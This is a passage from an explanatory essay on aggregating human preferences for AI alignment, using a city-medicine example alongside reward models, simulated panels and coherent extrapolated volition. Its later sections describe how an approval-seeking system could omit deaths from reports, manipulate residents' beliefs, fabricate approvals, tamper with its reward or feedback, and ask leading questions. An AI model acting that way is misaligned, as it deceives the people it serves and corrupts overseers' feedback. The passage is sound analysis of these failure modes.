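Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry fitting and a wide family of similar methods can break both. The second failure is less surprising, since the medicine example already shows it when every option has its own free score. The first is new, because with free scores neither the Borda rule nor any other standard voting rule ever overrules a unanimous preference.

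Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen with an example that needs only one rater. In everyday terms, the rater cares a lot about accuracy and a little about polish. Answer 1 is far more polished than answer 2 and equally accurate. Answer 3 is slightly more accurate than answer 2 and slightly less polished. The rater likes answer 1 best, then 3, then 2. Suppose the model has a limited total weight to divide between the two features. Answer 1 differs from the others mainly in polish, and by a large amount, while answers 2 and 3 are so alike that ordering them correctly barely improves the fit. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to polish, and the model ranks answer 3 below answer 2. With several raters, no imposed limit on the weights is needed, because high weights worsen the fit wherever the raters disagree.

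Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can persist when the model is made more flexible, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. They had more success changing the data. When the score is a weighted sum, and under some further assumptions, the model's ranking agrees with unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space evenly and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. Even under these conditions, the ranking can fail majority consistency.

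The first axiom matters even though large crowds seldom agree unanimously, because the voters Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind are the principles in a written constitution. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness could easily all favour the same answer, and a model that broke the axiom might reward an answer that was worse by all three.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. It then gives first place to the answer with the highest count among those that some set of feature weights could rank first, and fills each later place in the same way, never reversing a unanimous preference. Applying the rule requires the majority's choice on every pair, which developers would have to estimate from samples. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how often a commercial reward model's rankings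 contradict its raters' judgments.

### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. A few users need that information to afford college. Training on pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users a little and badly hurts the few who need the information.

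Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Comparisons can recover it in some cases, such as when people's opinions vary around the average in the same reasonably well-behaved way for every answer. The grants don't meet that condition, because opinions about them vary much more than opinions about, say, essay tips. Asking people for numerical ratings and averaging them would take strong preferences into account, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

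*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much benefit people can lose this way. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and a number β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

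For example, in a group of a hundred people with β = 5, suppose twenty value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other eighty value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The twenty almost always choose their favourite, but the eighty have such a weak preference that they reject it only 62% of the time. The favourite has an average value of 0.2 and every other answer 0.08, but all the pooled comparisons come out at about 50%, so the data don't show the difference.

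When each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 at β = 5. The Borda rule's worst-case distortion is higher than this bound but at most its square, about 6.4 at β = 5. RLHF has a further difficulty because developers normally keep the trained model close to the original one. Raters may mostly compare other answers with one that the model will hardly ever give. The reward model then scores those answers by how they do against that one, and can rank them badly wrong. In such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

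Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It works without reward scores, looking for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted model. When majority preferences form a cycle, the resulting model mixes several answers. In the medicine example, it always chooses A, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. But if the 51 barely prefer A to B and the 49 dread A, B does far more good. The guarantee limits the worst possible loss but doesn't ensure a better result in every case.

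These are all bounds on what could go wrong, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate the loss for any real chatbot. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models by users' votes, also fits a Bradley-Terry model, so the top-ranked language model may not be the most useful on average.

Slightly richer feedback would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of voters and how common each type is. The time someone takes to decide may also indicate how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that developers can at least see where people are divided.

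### Letting models of the voters vote

Noothigattu and colleagues' system for self-driving cars keeps voters separate for longer. It uses each visitor's choices on the Moral Machine website to estimate how much weight that person gives to each of 23 features of an accident. The system can then predict how that person would judge accidents they never saw. A car in an emergency has only a split second to decide, which is too short to run more than a million individual models, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights in advance. The car would choose whichever option scored highest on those average weights.

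They proved that almost any sensible voting rule, applied to the averaged model, would select that same option. The averaging makes the choice of rule irrelevant because it represents society as one slightly erratic person, which leaves little disagreement for the rules to handle differently.

To check how much the averaging loses, they compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count over a sample of the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% with ten. This doesn't test whether the individual models are accurate, and those were based on only about 14 choices per visitor. In simulations with invented voters, the method identified the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4% with 100. Some of the researchers later used the approach with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen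 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object to the averaging. They consider a population with a majority and a minority, each united in its views, and count how often the minority gets its way when the two disagree. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups disagree more often. By their formulas, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes if it disagrees with the majority in half of all cases, but only about one in eight if it disagrees in five cases out of six. The minority can lose even more if people misreport their views.

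Real groups are always more varied than this, but Feffer and colleagues say variety would not make the problem disappear. A separate majority vote on every case would be even harsher on the minority, who would lose every dispute. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean would also be harsher.

Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, in which the designer picks one person at random and applies that person's views to everybody. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average. Economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) soften this objection in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* by proving that, when people's preferences are weighted sums of known features, one model can give each person the same expected benefit as the lottery without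 imposing one randomly chosen person's views on everybody.

### Alternatives to one average

A designer who worries about minorities can judge each possible standard by how it treats the group that does worst under it. In the medicine example, rule A gives 49 residents their last choice and rule B gives nobody theirs, so this test favours B, at least if everyone's last choice counts as equally bad. But the test can let a small group with strong objections block something that would greatly help everyone else. The designer also has to decide what counts as a group.

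Wojtowicz and colleagues work out a more moderate version. The designer limits how much any person or group may lose, compared with deciding by coin toss, and looks for the model that does the most good within that limit. They summarise everything a model does as a list of numbers, and each person's gain or loss is a weighted sum of those numbers. This makes finding the best model within the limits a standard optimisation problem. The method requires a separate estimate of each person's or group's preferences, which developers lose when they pool their raters' judgments.

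Other rules reward agreement between groups that usually disagree. *Collective Constitutional AI* did this by keeping the statements with the most support across two clusters of opinion. One way to score such agreement is to multiply the groups' approval rates. A proposal that 60% of each group approves scores 0.36. A proposal that 95% of one group and 30% of the other approve scores 0.285, although its average approval is higher if the groups are the same size. Halpern and colleagues discuss a similar idea that multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. If one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, their sums are equal but the first has the higher product.

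These rules suit a public body that has to keep the trust of both sides. Like the Borda rule, they tend to favor bland proposals, since vague wording easily wins approval from every side. They also need better data than most developers collect. If each person compares those two answers once, half will prefer the first and half the second, but the same split would appear if nobody cared either way.

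Finally, developers can keep several models. They can sort raters into groups with similar views and fit a reward model to each, or look for a small set of models whose choices split in the same proportions as the population's. A chatbot could then show a user several answers, use the model closest to her views, or pick a model at random for each conversation. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that matching each user's views will narrow what she reads and reinforce what she already thinks. Separate models also work only where different people can get different answers. The city has one stock of medicine, so at most it could switch between rules, using rule A for 51 of every 100 doses and rule B for the other 49. Two patients in the same condition might then get different decisions because they arrived in different weeks.

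## Updating a moral theory from approval

Suppose the city has combined its residents' ratings and found 70% approval for an allocation. The system must then work out how far that result should change its moral theory. It can treat this as an inference problem by starting with several theories that might be right, predicting how people would respond if each were right, and shifting its belief towards the theories whose predictions best matched the actual ratings.

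In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built part of such a system. Their software agents divide their credence, or degree of belief, among several ethical theories. The designer fixes the credences beforehand, perhaps after surveying the people affected. Ecoffet and Lehman leave open how an agent could revise them from experience. An agent can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

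### Seven approvals in ten

Suppose the city's system initially assigns 50% probability to rule A (most years gained) and 50% to rule B (years gained and severity). It proposes giving a dose to the severely ill patient instead of the moderately ill one, which follows from rule B but not from rule A. Its model of the raters predicts that each resident will approve with probability 0.7 if rule B is right and 0.4 if rule A is right. Ten residents rate the proposal, and seven approve.

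An approval is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as likely if rule B is right as it is if rule A is right, so each approval multiplies the odds on rule B by 1.75. A disapproval has a probability of 0.3 if rule B is right and 0.6 if rule A is, so each one halves the odds. The odds start at 1 to 1, and after seven approvals and three disapprovals they are 1.75⁷ × 0.5³, or about 6.3 to 1. The system should now be about 86% confident in rule B. If only five residents had approved, its confidence should have fallen to 34%, because five is closer to the four approvals expected under rule A than to the seven expected under rule B.

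Now suppose the system had added an explanation that praised the residents for their compassion, and that this flattery would have produced 70% approval whichever rule was right. Every rating is then equally likely under both rules, so the system should stay at 50%. If it overlooked the effect of its explanation, it would wrongly arrive at 86% from the same ten ratings. If it thought there was an even chance that the flattery had worked this way, it should end up at about 63%. Even a system with no incentive to flatter has to allow for how its wording affects the answers.

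The system also needs a way to act while it still gives rule A a 14% chance. In the simplest method that Ecoffet and Lehman consider, the agent multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence in the theory and adds up the results. This works badly if the theories have no common scale. If rule A's scores run into the thousands and rule B's stop at ten, rule A's scores will determine nearly every choice. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried giving every theory the same budget of votes and weighting the votes by credence. A theory's whole budget could then go to an action that it scored only slightly higher than the others, so a sensible compromise might lose. Rescaling the scores so that each theory's scores vary by the same amount prevents this, but seems to make the choice more sensitive to which other options are on the list.

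### Where the rater model comes from

The result depended heavily on the figures 0.7 and 0.4, which did not come from the ratings. The same seven approvals would have left rule B at 14% if the two figures had been swapped.

More data cannot fully solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the result of two hidden things, what the person values and how they turn those values into choices. They prove that any set of values fits any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person chooses. The residents who favour severely ill patients might care about severity and choose sensibly. They might also care about nothing and approve out of habit, or want the sickest to suffer and always choose the opposite of what they want. All three accounts predict the same ratings,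 so even a system that could foresee every choice the residents would ever make could not tell from those choices which account is true.

Scientists usually resolve this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here, because some absurd accounts are simpler than the sensible one. The account in which people want the opposite and choose what they don't want is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses both halves. This part of their argument is less rigorous than the proof, because it depends on how simplicity is measured. They also accept that existing methods of inferring values can work well on well-specified problems.

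They conclude that designers have to assume something about what people value or how people go wrong. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on who is being irrational. A designer can draw on that agreement, but the designer's ethical views then enter through the rater model, even if the public alone decides the moral theory.

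### What approval is evidence of

The example also left open what it means for rule B to be "right". Suppose 90 of the hundred residents approve of rule A, but the other ten object that counting years gained works against people whose disabilities shorten their lives, and nobody has an answer to this objection. How the system should respond depends on what it treats approval as evidence of.

If approval is evidence of people's present attitudes, the system has learned that about 90% of residents like rule A. The objection counts as ten people's opinion, and its quality makes no difference unless it persuades others. This reading stays close to the data, but Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, points out that a record of preferences leaves out a lot. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. A bare preference also gives little guidance when circumstances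 change. American law used to hold that a landowner controlled the air above the land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A system that knew only that people favoured unlimited ownership, and not why, could not have worked out that a height limit would do landowners little harm and make air travel possible.

If approval is evidence of what people would think after reflection, the ten residents' argument helps to predict the views of the other 90. The system could show it to twenty of them. If fifteen changed their minds, the original approvals would be weak evidence of the residents' considered view. If none did, the system could be more confident in rule A. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* connects this reading to a theory of what moral words mean. On that theory, asking what is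 right means asking what an idealised version of oneself would want, given all the facts, all the arguments and full self-knowledge. The answer then depends partly on psychology, and a majority can be wrong about it.

If approval is evidence of moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the residents are more like witnesses, and the system has to estimate how reliable they are. It might decide that the ten are right even if the other 90 would never be persuaded. Some philosophers doubt that people are reliable witnesses, because human values evolved by helping our ancestors survive and reproduce, and values need not be true to do that. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments mean for AI. This reading gives a good argument the most weight, but it is the most dangerous if the system reasons badly about ethics, because the system could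 dismiss any number of disapproving ratings as mistakes.

Ratings cannot show which of the three readings is correct, because any set of ratings is compatible with all of them. Some designers may not need to know. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible set of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from the maximalist aim of finding the correct or best values. Only the maximalist has to say what would make values correct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, which the people concerned would negotiate. A rating would then be evidence of whether the system had done its job properly, much like a patient's review of a doctor.

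### When a majority is probably right

Condorcet's jury theorem applies only if there is a correct answer for voters to find, so it has little bearing on present attitudes. It can apply to moral facts or to the verdict people would reach after reflection. If 101 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 97.9% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2.1%, and adding voters lowers it further.

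The 97.9% is an average over all the results such a group might produce. A close vote is much weaker evidence. If 100 such voters prefer rule A to rule B by 51 to 49, as the city's residents did, 49 votes on each side cancel out. The remaining two votes give odds of 1.5² to 1, which makes rule A about 69% likely to be right if both rules were equally likely to be right before the vote.

If a system's voters were known to be right 40% of the time, the system could do the opposite of what they chose. Measuring their accuracy would require testing them on questions with known answers. A hospital can check a doctor's diagnoses against later test results, but there is no similar check on a moral judgment.

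The theorem can fail when voters share an error, even if the average voter is more often right than wrong. Suppose that on four questions out of five, each voter has a 70% chance of being right. On the fifth, everyone has read the same misleading news report, which lowers the chance to 20%. Each voter is still right 60% of the time. But the majority is nearly always right on the ordinary questions and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about 80% of the time, whether there are 101 voters or a million.

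The same problem affects the Bayesian calculation. With the original rater model, 70 approvals from 100 residents would give odds of about 96 million to 1 in favour of rule B. Few people should be that confident in a moral theory because 70 people in one city approved of it. If the system allows a 10% chance that some shared influence would have produced 70% approval under either rule, the odds cannot rise above 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%, however many residents respond at that rate. After enough responses, the system would learn more from a few people who had not seen the news report than from thousands more who had.

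*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about plans to have AI agents do alignment research. Much of that research consists of tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The paper adds that existing methods of supervising such work may fail because they lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a source of error.

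### Raters who err in the same direction

Yudkowsky thinks predictable human error makes it deadly for a powerful AI to maximise human ratings. He sets out the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.)

Suppose residents give an allocation two extra points out of ten when the patient's file includes a photograph. Over a thousand ratings, their random errors largely cancel out, but the effect of the photograph remains, and extra ratings only measure it more precisely. The model that best predicts the ratings will therefore give higher scores to allocations that favour photographed patients. A system that acts on those scores will favour those patients, and a more capable one will find other situations in which people's mistakes raise the score. Yudkowsky holds that a system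 that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a sceptic asks why a slightly wrong learned standard would be catastrophic. The other participant agrees that an error would be tolerable if it were small everywhere, but he expects ratings to be wildly wrong in some situations and strong optimisation to lead the system into them. He gives the mild example of a day at a theme park, where he might spend 95% of his time in queues but they would make up only about 30% of his memory of the day. The sceptic suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy people might be enough to rule out every seriously wrong idea of happiness. The other participant thinks an AI could well learn a roughly human idea of happiness, but would probably learn to pursue high ratings instead.

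Other researchers accept that raters make systematic errors but think good supervision could limit the harm. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, one researcher mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's point but hoped the process supervising a model could be smarter than the model, so that the model could not easily exploit the process's errors. Another was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the feedback that matters most. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes methods that break a hard judgment into easier ones that people make reliably. For example, residents might check the survival figures separately from deciding how much severity should count.

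Designers could also assume that people answer some small share of questions wrongly, without knowing which ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* outlines a debate in which a claim succeeds only if it survives an opponent who may rewrite that share of the human answers. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the share when many of the questions have no known answer, a particular difficulty in ethics. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can also cause systematic errors in methods designed to help people check more capable models.

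It also helps somewhat that systematic errors are predictable, because a system can correct for an error it can describe. The city could remove the photographs, or include their effect in its rater model. However, this kind of correction only works when people agree on what counts as an error. Almost everyone would say that a photograph should not affect who gets the medicine, but if residents consistently favoured parents of young children, some people would call that a bias and others would call it a value the residents were right to hold.

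### Coherent extrapolated volition

A designer could try to work out what people would conclude under better conditions, instead of correcting errors one at a time. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces this idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had developed further together.

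The prediction can go wrong in three ways, which Yudkowsky calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread means that nobody can predict what the person would want. Muddle means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. The AI should act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and clearly. A clear, strong wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this differs from a majority vote. The ten residents who object to rule A could therefore prevail if their objection survived reflection and the other residents' support for the rule turned out to be weak.

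It should also take less agreement to stop something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor one for filling everyone's life with them. If its predictions became too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

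Where people's wishes would still conflict after reflection, Arbital says the AI should not intervene. The AI would stop people from being killed but would not choose their pizza toppings. But a city with one dose left has to give it to someone. For small conflicts of this kind, Arbital suggests looking for an option acceptable to both people and tossing a coin if there isn't one.

Giving extra weight to strong wishes can also give power to people who strongly want to hurt others, a risk Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg. Arbital had suggested that a few people who cared deeply about animals could protect them, as in a proposed "parliament" of moral theories where delegates bargain over decisions. In one version, if the bargaining fails, a delegate chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to torment everyone else, and a tormentor in charge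 would do a hundred times as much harm as anyone else would do good. The 1% chance of a tormentor becoming dictator would cancel out the benefit of the other 99%, so everyone else would concede almost anything to avoid the draw.

Supporters also hope that people who disagree about values could agree on this method of choosing them, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment to measure it. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* gives a reason to doubt the value of such agreement. Believers from rival religions might all be happy to let God decide what an AI should do, because each expects God to agree with them. That agreement may not last once they learn the answer. Nobody is close to building such a system. Yudkowsky now considers the target far too complicated for a first attempt at highly capable AI, and Arbital recommends starting with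 AI that carries out limited tasks.

### Leike's simulated panels

In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a first step developers could take with the language models of that year. The proposal starts from mini-publics, small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, so nobody could convene one for each of the millions of value questions a chatbot faces.

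Leike proposes that developers collect a set of such questions and pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about them. AI assistants would supply facts and possible compromises, and the people would make the value judgments. Each participant would write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. Developers would then train a language model on the recorded discussions to imitate how a person with a given background deliberates. When a new question came up, copies of the model would discuss it, each imitating a person with a different background, and the system would combine their conclusions, for example by ranked voting.

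Leike imagined a button in ChatGPT that would let a user object to an answer. Pressing it would start a simulated panel, whose discussion the user could read or join. If the panel disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then into training. He estimated that one dollar would pay for a simulated discussion that would take people dozens of hours. He did not want to replace real panels or democratic institutions, and thought people should always take part in important decisions.

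Leike presents the plan as a concrete step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but it stays much closer to people's current values, because the simulated panel is supposed to reach the decision that a real one would reach today. If people's values change, developers have to record new discussions, so any moral progress happens at human speed. Leike would eventually like the simulated people to be smarter, but he notes that education tends to change people's values, so a smarter panel might no longer represent the people it was modelled on.

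He lists other weaknesses. Most people would never take part, and nobody would be to blame for a bad decision, because no person would have made it. The models might reproduce stereotypes, and the models of the time were poor at simulating people who change their minds. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) have since studied language agents that stand in for individual members of a group.

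Leike prefers to test simulated panels by comparing their decisions with those of real panels. This assumes that real panels are fairly consistent with each other. Similarly, Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, which uses deliberative polls to assess how chatbots influence opinion, has to assume that a different random sample would not have changed its mind very differently. Leike would rerun each simulation with different participants to see whether the decision stayed the same.

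### The distance from real judgments

Anyone who doubts that 70 of the hundred residents approved of an allocation can recount the ratings. A simulated panel's decision is harder to check, because the city would have to convene a real panel for comparison and could afford to do so for only a few questions. Coherent extrapolated volition can't be checked this way at all, because it depends on what people would want if they had knowledge and reasoning ability that nobody has.

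This matters for legitimacy as well as accuracy. Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that giving even real mini-publics the power to decide would make a political system less democratic. A simulated panel has even less claim to that power, because no citizen took part in its decision, and it lacks whatever authority an actual vote would have. Yudkowsky thinks that people should not usually go beyond what a friend would readily agree to once it was explained, and that if the friend hears the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. He makes an exception for a superintelligence because he thinks that obeying a dangerous wish to the letter could amount to murder.

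The further a prediction moves from what people have said, the more the system has to fill in for itself. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) studied language models' predictions of which policies would serve voters' long-term interests. The predictions moved closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues, but on issues without clear expert agreement they became more biased and often reflected the model's own default position. The pattern was strongest for Republican and lower-income voters, and clearer in larger models. If the city's system did the same, it could report its own default position on rule A as the view the city's residents would reach after reflection.

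## How a system comes to pursue the rating itself

A careful learner has to discount any approvals that the city's system might have produced by praising the residents for their compassion, but a system that seeks approval has no reason to. Praise raises approval, so training that rewards approval also rewards praise.

### Four ways to gain ten approvals

Suppose 70 of the 100 residents approve of this month's allocation under rule B (years gained and severity), and the system scores better if 80 approve next month.

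It could act better, for instance by adding the minimum benefit that some objectors want, which might bring ten of them round.

It could also keep the same allocation and make it look better. The monthly report might describe the patients who recovered and leave out those who died waiting. Ten more residents would then approve of an allocation they would condemn if they saw all the figures.

The system can also win approval by changing what the residents want or believe. It might add a line to every appointment reminder from the hospital saying that decent people put the sickest first. After a few months, ten residents have adopted that view, so they approve even after reading the full figures.

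Finally, the system could change the record or the set of raters, for instance by counting unreturned forms as approvals or by polling only the families of patients who received a dose. It doesn't always need access to a database to do this, because patients who die without the medicine do not return forms, and their deaths remove some of the people who would have disapproved of the allocation.

The city wants only the better allocation, but the recorded approval is 80% in all four cases, so nobody can tell from that number how the system reached it. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* describes the same ambiguity from the agent's side. People might send an agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, and leave the agent to work out what it was. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them. Nothing it observes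 could prove this wrong, because people sent a reward every time a good outcome earned one.

An auditor with more information would detect some of these methods. Comparing the monthly report with the patients' files would reveal the missing deaths, and counting the returned forms would reveal the invented approvals. But these checks would not reveal that the message in the reminders had changed residents' minds, because those residents know the facts and sincerely approve. The auditor would have to know what they used to think and why that changed.

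In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) define deception and manipulation without reference to what a system intends. A system deceives someone if her response benefits the system and would make sense if some false claim were true. Withholding information can count as deception. A system manipulates someone if her response benefits it and comes about because it bypassed her reasoning, gave her a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or put her under pressure. "Benefit" here can mean a higher reward, which designers can measure, so a wrong survival figure that does not raise the system's reward is a mistake rather than deception. Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition of manipulation is broad and could cover frightening pictures of smoking's effects, even if the pictures help smokers to quit.

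### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2001 designing intelligent machines to value human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when people were unhappy.

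In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a euphoria-inducing drug or an enormous number of tiny mannequins would satisfy this goal. He added that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied by email the next day that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness went with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, and that this had never led him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

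In 2004 he revised the proposal so that the machine would keep learning what counts as happiness, with people's agreement reinforcing its definition. This made the proposal a kind of approval loop, because people's agreement would change the standard the machine used to judge its own conduct.

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter that asked whether a superintelligent machine built to the 2001 design would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. In an email that June, Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell them apart and still count both as smiles. Its training examples would have included no microscopic faces, so it could not have learned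 from them how to classify one.

To illustrate the problem, Yudkowsky used a story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. In an earlier email, Yudkowsky had written that people could not correct a superintelligent machine's mistake in time. Nobody tells the machine that microscopic smiling faces don't count while it is too weak to make them, and once it is powerful, it can make so many that people's frowns hardly affect the total.

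Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what a human being is, and that a capable machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence and suggested that such a machine might classify tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) then considered a machine that had learned exactly what a smile is. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but with enough power it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them.

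In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his design would fail, because the machine would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He added that this made the smiley-face argument moot. His concession matters more for approval loops than the smiley-face argument does, because the design could fail even if the modified people were really satisfied and the machine classified their satisfaction correctly. In the 2006 exchange, Hibbard had also suggested that the machine should count anyone who died as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people.

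### From the reward button to feedback tampering

A program that maximises its reward, like the chess program that tampers with its own sensor, can go wrong without having learned any idea of happiness. If a trainer gave the reward by pressing a button, a sufficiently capable program would take the button from her, tape it down and stop anyone from removing the tape. Animals can behave similarly. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through an electrode did so so much that they forgot to eat and sleep.

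A system that learns its reward from people can also influence those people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two main forms of tampering. An agent can tamper with the function that computes its reward, either by rewriting the code or by influencing the feedback that trains it. The paper uses the term "feedback tampering" only for influencing the feedback, a narrower sense than the one used here. An agent can also tamper with the information the function receives, like a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. In the city, the residents serve as the reward function. Omitting the deaths from the report tampers with the residents' information, and sending the appointment reminders tampers with the residents themselves.

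Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world in which an agent is supposed to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function initially gives +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond, by mistake. If the agent visits the square where its user stands, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares let the agent change the numbers itself. The agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and delivering both rocks and diamonds. It can also gain without changing the numbers, by avoiding the user so that it keeps getting the mistaken reward for rocks. The city's system could do something similar by delaying a poll that it predicted would go badly.

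### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

A system can also tamper with feedback through the way it asks questions. Suppose a rater holds one of two sets of values, X or Y, and the system considers them equally likely. The system scores 10 for serving X if she holds X, 4 for serving Y if she holds Y, and 0 for serving the wrong set. It asks her a question and then serves whichever set her answer indicates.

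A neutral question gets a true answer, and the system scores 10 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 7. A leading question always gets the answer X. If the score depends on the answer, the system scores 10 every time. If the score depends on the values the rater held beforehand, the system scores 10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5.

Even a slightly slanted question can raise the system's score if the raters' answers determine that score. Suppose the wording leads one in ten of the raters who hold Y to answer X. The average score rises to 7.3 when calculated from the raters' answers, but falls to 6.8 when calculated from the values they held beforehand. Training could therefore move the system from a neutral question to a leading one in small steps, each of which raises its score.

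| Question | Chance of the answer X | Average score by the answer | Average score by the values held beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 50% | 7 | 7 |
| Slightly leading | 55% | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Always gets X | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| X and Y labels swapped | 50% | 7 | 0 |

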